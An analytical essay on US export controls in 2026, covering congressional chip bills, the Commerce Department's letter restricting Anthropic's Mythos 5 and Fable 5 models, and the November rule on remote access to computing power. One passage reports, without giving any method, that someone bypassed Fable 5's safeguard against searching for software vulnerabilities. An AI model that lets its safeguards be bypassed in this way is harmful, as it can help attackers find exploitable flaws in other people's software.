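A year later Congress was close to passing tougher measures. Besides the MATCH Act, the annual defence bill was due to include two others:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
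- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking inventories, to prevent smuggling.

Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Shortly before Huang testified to the Senate in early December, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

A scandal and an election had changed the politics more than any new evidence about whether the controls worked. Huang resigned in November after admitting to extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Officials were investigating her Singapore company over possible chip smuggling. Beijing denied any espionage, and Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November,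 a day after Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Democrats had meanwhile won both houses of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work for the chip measures.

This fits the repair explanation better than learning from success, because the scandal drew attention to possible leaks. Bipartisan support for the bills had begun well before the scandal. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on foreign data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, although it had not endorsed the three bills.

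If Congress writes a control into law, a president cannot easily trade it away. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by having little freedom to concede, because the other side then has to concede instead. But China has no reason to make concessions for relief that the president cannot deliver. The AI Overwatch Act would remove only part of the president's freedom to concede. If it became law in December 2026 and Congress did not extend its 18-month ban, the ban would end in mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump has suggested for Blackwell sales.

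## How controls were extended from chips to remote computing and AI models

The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 mostly applied when a company shipped something. But a person abroad can use an American AI model, or rent time on an American chip, without the hardware moving. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two AI models made by the American company Anthropic, but it backed down within three weeks. In November it restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies.

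### A control that nobody enforced

American export controls first covered AI models in January 2025, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, as the British academics Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed would need nearly four months to perform that many.

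Companies could not send such weights to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies based in the closest allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Models that anyone could download were exempt. BIS abandoned the rule before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the control on weights stayed in the regulations, without effect, for another 18 months.

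### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models. Mythos 5 could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against such use, had been on sale for three days. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

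Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second power is a poor basis for a worldwide requirement, which also covered users such as hospitals in Canada.

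Officials told Anthropic that someone had found a way to bypass the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

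Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, according to S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter and were not required to. He would not say whether the head of Amazon had raised the alarm, as the press had reported, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

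If a growing threat explains the letter, the government should have treated other models with the same abilities the same way. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the government had even tested those models. Another possible explanation is the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had blacklisted the company as a security risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that officials had singled the company out. Without a published assessment of the models, outsiders cannot tell how much the threat or the dispute mattered.

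The department relaxed the requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. On 30 June the department relaxed the restrictions on Fable 5 too, and foreign customers regained access the next day, with tighter safeguards. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, so some conditions may have remained.

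### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her code, the model runs in an American data centre and she receives only the answer, not the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export, as long as nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

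Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not reveal it. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. Lutnick exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June, so the requirement then mostly covered access through prompts, where its legal basis is weaker.

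The government's best argument is that access to a model allows distillation, which might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Object code, the form in which most software reaches its users, raises a similar problem. Computers can run it but people can hardly read it, though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original source code with great effort. The regulations still do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

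The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested more narrowly that a single answer could be controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to develop a controlled item. This theory would cover instructions for building a restricted machine, but not the programmer's corrected code. It also doesn't match what Lutnick did, since he restricted the two models as a whole without saying which controlled items they could help build.

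The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House but not the Senate, would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as clarification. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June, but a court has little reason to rule on a requirement that the government has since dropped.

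### Who needs a licence under the November rule

The November rule restricts a service by controlling the hardware that provides it. It took effect on 19 November, and an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows will give certain companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into chips. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

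12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and 758 of them exceed the limit. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. That allowance covered everything a customer bought, whereas the new limit counts only the computing power a data centre provides to the restricted companies. A data centre in Japan could therefore rent 100,000 chips to European customers without reaching the new limit.

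Now suppose that the Japanese data centre has 2,000 H100s. It rents 600 to a Chinese company and 100 to a Korean one that is training a model for a Chinese client. Both count, because the rule covers indirect access:

700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.1 million

This is just under the limit. If the Chinese company then rents another 100 chips at a second site, and the two sites share their workloads, BIS counts the sites together, for a total of 12.7 million. Anyone who knowingly supplies more chips to either site then needs a licence.

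A smaller data centre may need a licence too, because BIS now interprets its October 2023 rule as covering chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. If a data centre has 400 H100s and rents 250 to a Chinese company, it provides only about 4 million TPP, but that is 62.5% of its capacity. The bureau maintains that the rule always covered such cases, and has told companies that broke it to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

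Data centre operators are also responsible. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Chip sellers must obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

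The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The main limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States, since nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company that loses access to a data centre in Malaysia might therefore rent the same kind of chips in Virginia.

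When someone ships a chip, the rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. The basis is weaker when an operator only takes on a new customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had asked Congress for the authority it now claims.

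### Was it a "logical extension"?

BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Most of its parts do come from earlier measures.

| Part of the November rule | Where officials had used it before |
|---|---|
| A limit measured in TPP | Chip controls, October 2023 |
| A test based on the parent company's headquarters | Chip controls, October 2023 |
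| Suspicion of data centres that train models for Chinese companies | Guidance to exporters, May 2025 |
| Checks on a data centre's remote users | Conditions for H200 sales to China, January 2026 |

In the Federal Register, BIS had already required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen out unauthorised remote users. Officials could therefore build the November rule largely from tested definitions, which lowered F, the one-off cost in the decision rule. But calling the control an extension also helps BIS legally. If the 2023 rule already covered rented computing power, the bureau needs no new authority from Congress, and its earlier advice that the rule did not apply looks like a misunderstanding.

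The Megaspeed affair seems at first to explain the rule better. Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Jensen Huang scandal, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and denies wrongdoing. BIS released the rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned.

Four days is far too short to write a rule of more than 130 pages. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described plans for one, citing The Information. The article gave a different trigger, the Chinese model Kimi K3. In July a White House official had accused Moonshot, which developed the model, of distilling American models and training on Nvidia servers in Thailand. The gap in the controls had been public knowledge since at least January 2025, when the chip analyst Dylan Patel described in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*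 how Chinese companies were renting chips from American cloud providers and in Malaysia.

The scandal may still explain the rule's timing. BIS, the bureau responsible for the rule, made the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, while Commerce held back. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

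The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that the department blacklisted the company on 23 November. The department had added nobody else since October 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed chip firm, linked to Nvidia CEO's suspected spy lover* (2026) reports that it had held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. This year-long pause is evidence that the department does not keep adding controls out of habit.

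The November rule mainly closes a gap in the existing controls. It covers the same buyers and the same chips as before, but many of those buyers had been renting the chips abroad. The administration had helped to widen this gap. Once BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips they could not buy, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. Still, Chinese companies had more reason to rent abroad because they could not legally buy the best chips. Officials could therefore see the rentals as proof that the original controls had worked at the border, and so as a reason to extend them.

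There is little sign that the June letter served as a template. In November BIS regulated the machines but not the model's answers, and it did not use the emerging-technology power or a worldwide ban on foreign users. The letter's method was familiar, since the department had often sent is-informed letters to chip companies. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions, as those to Nvidia and AMD did in 2022. This time, the next published rule removed the only existing control on AI models.

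### What the letter and the deleted control left behind

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights and the accompanying version of the foreign direct product rule. A company can therefore export the weights of a closed model without the licence that the 2025 rule would have required. The government gave up this published control only months after arguing that mere access to two such models was dangerous enough to need a licence. A future administration can reuse the old text to control weights again, but it would have to persuade companies that it meant to enforce the control.

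The deletion did not affect the powers Lutnick had used in June. He had told Anthropic that he could change the terms of access at any time, and in July Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for such cooperation. The letter, which came after the order, made refusing to take part look riskier.

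On 26 June, at the government's request, one developer limited early access to new models to a small group of approved partners. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. If the June letter encouraged the developers to cooperate, counting only later controls would miss that effect. But the developers may also have been worried about misuse, and the executive order already asked for their cooperation.

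Data centre operators who relied on an old rule staying unenforced now have to apply for licences or give up large customers. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a new tiered licensing system for chips, then dropped it little more than a week later after the industry objected. With two worldwide schemes abandoned and the old rule reinterpreted, companies have good reason to wait to see whether BIS enforces the next rule before they spend much on complying with it.

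The US government at first made no exception for its allies, who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

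The comparison explains why a withdrawn control can still drive customers away, since restoring access does not remove the power to cut it off again. It is a weaker guide to how many countries will build their own AI. Many governments had national AI programmes before June 2026, so the letter can at most have strengthened the case for them. A satellite system also stays useful for years, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model grows two to three and a half times a year. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think that most countries should settle for guaranteed access to American models, shared regional computing and the ability to run open-weight models on their own machines.

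An open-weight model keeps working whatever Washington decides, but it may be a poor replacement for the models that became unavailable in June. In tests published by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software vulnerabilities, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it on about 20 on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing new versions, although governments could keep the ones they had already downloaded.
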